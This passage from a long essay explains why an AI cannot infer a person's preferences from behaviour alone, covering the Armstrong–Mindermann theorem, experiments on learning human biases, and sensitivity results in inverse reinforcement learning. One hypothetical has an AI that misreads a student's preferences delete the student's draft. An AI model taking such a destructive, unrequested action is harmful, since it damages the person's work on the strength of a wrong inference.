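His test case is a rocket on a circular track with a station five squares wide. The controls respond too weakly 5% of the time. Suppose the best plan with perfect controls would be to speed up by 1 for three more turns and then brake, but the best plan with these controls is to start braking now. If the pilot speeds up anyway, the pilot may not want to dock, may be overconfident about the controls, or may have made an error.

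The pilot's later actions can distinguish a mistake from overconfidence. A pilot who made a mistake will try to undo it on the next turn, while an overconfident pilot will carry on with the plan and make hurried corrections near the station. If pilots make a mistake on one turn in a hundred, three wrong accelerations in a row would happen by accident only once in a million attempts, but an overconfident pilot would be expected to make all three.

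Trips on which the controls work throughout also help. An overconfident pilot then docks without moving back and forth first, which shows that these moves on other trips were corrections and not something the pilot enjoys. Armstrong has no clear answer for a pilot who has learned to compensate for overconfidence, for example by approaching too cautiously and then manoeuvring recklessly at the end.

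Armstrong would detect a prejudice by presenting the same facts in different ways. A pilot who avoids +2 out of a mistaken fear that the rocket will fall apart may react differently to "an acceleration of +2" and "the highest safe acceleration". In the Wagner case, the agent could offer to reveal the playlist while the pilot is planning the flight, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who really wants to fly fast to Wagner needs this information, while one with an unconscious prejudice sees no use for it. But a pilot who knows about their prejudice might also pay, to avoid the music. People could list the prejudices they know about, but they may forget some or describe them badly, for example by blaming all opera when only Wagner affects them.

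These distinctions also change how Armstrong would limit complexity. A limit on the number of preferences admits prejudices if it is generous and excludes real preferences if it is strict. He therefore suggests estimating the combined complexity of preferences, prejudices and biases, which probably varies less between people, and using the tests to tell them apart.

The tests for error and bias work only if the agent already knows that the pilot wants to dock. Armstrong later showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

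### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

A driver in the six-block town always takes the detour around the school, and each route counts as a single action. All of these pairs predict the driver's behaviour perfectly.

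| Planner | Value of the detour | Value of the school route |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best route | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst route | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes the detour whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Rational | −4 | −5 |
| Rational, except for a habit of taking the detour | −4 | −2 |

The last two pairs of planner and reward are sensible accounts of a driver who dislikes passing the school and a driver who is only in a hurry. The other three are degenerate, and anyone can build similar pairs for any policy. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Another reverses both that reward and the planner. In the third, the planner ignores the reward.

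The indifferent planner also proves the general theorem, since it can connect any reward to any policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If an AI acts on a reward chosen from behaviour alone, its policy is always at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some other candidate reward.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and argue as follows.

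1. Any pair that explains the behaviour can generate it, by applying the planner to the reward.
2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of any kind.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also takes only a few instructions, so favoring simpler pairs cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

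Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs take much longer to describe than degenerate ones, because a sensible pair has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, thinking of irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one day to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and cannot get these from behaviour.

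### Whether the argument proves too much

One critic accepted that the degenerate pairs exist but disputed the conclusion. Each degenerate pair contains a full description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest such description may be the person's real planner and real reward. If so, a search that starts with the simplest pairs would find the real one first. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the real pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour it produces.

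The critic added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could instead use a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and lists everything that happens, but most people trust that preferring simpler explanations will lead to the real laws.

Armstrong replied that physicists are finished once they can predict everything, including what would happen in other circumstances, but someone who could predict all human behaviour would still have to decide which parts were mistakes. A sensible pair contains that information because it gives how far each action falls short of what the person wants. The degenerate pairs give the same trivial answer everywhere. The sensible pair must therefore be longer, unless some simple calculation can extract the shortfalls from the behaviour. Armstrong took the failure to find such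 a calculation as evidence that none exists, while the critic thought Armstrong was assuming what he had to prove.

The critic is right that this part of the argument remains a conjecture. The reversed pair, which combines "take the worst" with the negative of the reward, is harder to dismiss, because "take the best" and "take the worst" need equally short programs, and so do a reward and its negative. The choice between the two pairs matters, unlike the choice between equivalent descriptions in physics, because an AI that wants to help the driver uses only the reward, and the reversed reward would lead it to do the opposite of what the driver wants.

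### What a stated objective rules out

A stated objective supplies some of the missing information. If the passenger says that each turn is worth −1, and the only other feature is the school street, the detour must be worth −4. This excludes all three degenerate pairs in the table.

However, an anti-rational planner paired with a different reward can also explain the detour. A driver who wanted to save time but always did the opposite would take it too. To rule this out, the learner needs a trip on which only the stated objective matters. If the driver takes the shorter of two ordinary streets, they are not acting against a wish to save time.

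The indifferent planner remains possible even then, because it reproduces every recorded trip whether the school weight is −3, 0 or 10. The statement limits the reward but not the planner, so the theorem still applies to everything the passenger left unsaid. Armstrong has made a similar point about excluding the degenerate pairs. Two bits of information are enough to remove them, but other pairs almost as bad remain, and a designer who excludes those too has practically written the right answer by hand.

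Trusting the statement is also a normative assumption. Speaking is a kind of behavior, so a planner could produce the same words whatever the speaker wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that only four tens would beat. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he does. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice said she was playing for money, that would not show which reward she has, because she might say the same while trying to flatter Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at whether she decides by calculating odds or by studying Bob.

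### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

A stated objective is more informative if the person plans in the same way across many tasks. Suppose the school is closed on Sundays, and the passenger says that only time matters then. If the driver takes the detour on 73% of weekdays and 73% of Sundays, the detour is probably a habit. If the share falls to 12% on Sundays, as weights of (−1, 0) predict, the driver probably takes the weekday detours because of the school.

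Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong model of the student's planning might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

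The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how often their moves would fail. A neural network learned to imitate their planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They compared this method with assuming a fixed planner and with learning the planner and the rewards together. The table gives the share of the best possible reward that an agent earned using the inferred reward, and how often the learner predicted the actions of an optimal demonstrator on new grids.

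| Method | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisily rational planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

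The last method predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless, as we would expect from the theorem. Good predictions of a driver's behaviour are therefore no evidence that a learner has inferred what the driver wants.

Known rewards helped, but the neural network planned imperfectly. When an exact planner replaced it, the reward inferred from the optimal demonstrator earned 98.1%. In this experiment the learner was also given the whole reward for most tasks, whereas Armstrong's agent is given part of the reward for every task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses data to learn how people behave. It needs a training set from the same kind of demonstrator to handle arbitrary kinds of behaviour.

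People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume a fixed policy. A new driver may take a long route at first only because they have not yet found the short one.

### How far small errors spread

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, even if it comes from data. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. If it causes a large one, then according to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, "we should probably give up on IRL".

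In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

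Even a tiny error in the discount factor can do this. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.90, and the driver may get an extra reward of 900 for entering the school street and −1000 for leaving it one turn later. Since 0.90 × 1000 = 900, the two cancel, so the learner can't tell whether the driver's reward includes them. If the true factor is 0.91, the extra reward is worth 900 − 910 = −10 per visit. Reversing the signs makes it worth +10, and larger numbers make the error as large as we like. Planning with 0.90 doesn't avoid the problem, because the driver's reward could include a similar pair that cancels at 0.91, and so doesn't affect the driver's behaviour, but doesn't cancel at 0.90.

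A stated objective can help by restricting the possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that such a restriction may avoid some of these results, provided that it does not rule out the true reward. If the reward can contain only a penalty per turn and a penalty for being in the school street, it cannot include separate rewards for entering and leaving that cancel out. Stating one term and leaving the rest unrestricted would not help.

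Another of their theorems shows that, for the noisily rational model and any other continuous one, small errors in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This is partly because their measure doesn't account for how strong a preference is. A driver who takes the detour 50.2% of the time appears to prefer it by 0.008, and one who takes it 49.8% of the time appears to prefer the school route by the same amount. Under this measure the two rewards are opposites, although acting on the wrong one would leave either driver almost as well off.

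#### When the noise level is wrong

A wrong consistency level β is harmless in ordinary IRL because it only rescales the reward. When a stated objective fixes part of the reward, the error distorts the rest. Suppose the driver's weights are −1 for a turn and −3 for the school, with a β of 1. If the learner fixes the turn weight at −1 but assumes a β of 2, it infers a school weight of −2.5. Assuming a β of 0.5 gives −4. The learner can detect the error because the turn weight is known. For two ordinary routes that differ by one turn, a β of 2 implies that the driver will choose the shorter one 88% of the time, but the driver does so only 73% of the time. The learner can use such trips to correct β before estimating the school weight.

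Other mistakes do not average out. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly wrong about the objective. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments only as well as the expert's mistaken objective does. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove this bias.

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives, they become impatient and take the $100 rather than wait another day. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, but hyperbolic discounting can, because value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that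 is best for them.

#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that tiny errors can be disastrous in the worst case. But their worst case needs a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

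The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights. If behaviour barely depends on some weight, c is close to zero and the bound is useless. If a person discounts the future differently from the model, the bound grows in proportion to the difference between the two discount factors.

Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's because it assumes that the data identify a single reward, which excludes hidden terms that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails, and that nobody has shown when c is large enough. A stated objective that leaves only a few weights unknown brings a learner closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe, as long as the demonstrations depend on all of those weights.

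Even a rough model of a bias can help. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating people with other biases as noisily rational led to very poor inferences in random problems and simulated driving. Inferences were often much better when the model had the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. So a designer who knows that drivers are short-sighted may not need to know exactly how short-sighted they are.

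### Evidence from people

Hong and colleagues also tested their result on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it as the demonstrator. The learner had to infer only the position of the pad.

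The learner modeled the players as a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program. As the imitation program's share rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. This is encouraging, but the best model was a copy of the demonstrator, which a designer would rarely have. Pooling ten players also hides their individual habits.

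The experiment resembles goal completion because only one part of the reward was missing. But that part was the target of the task, and the players had no unstated preferences about how to reach it. No published experiment seems to have given people with known biases a stated objective and tested whether a learner could infer what else they cared about. The studies of highway drivers combined a stated reward with real behaviour, but nobody knew what those drivers wanted.
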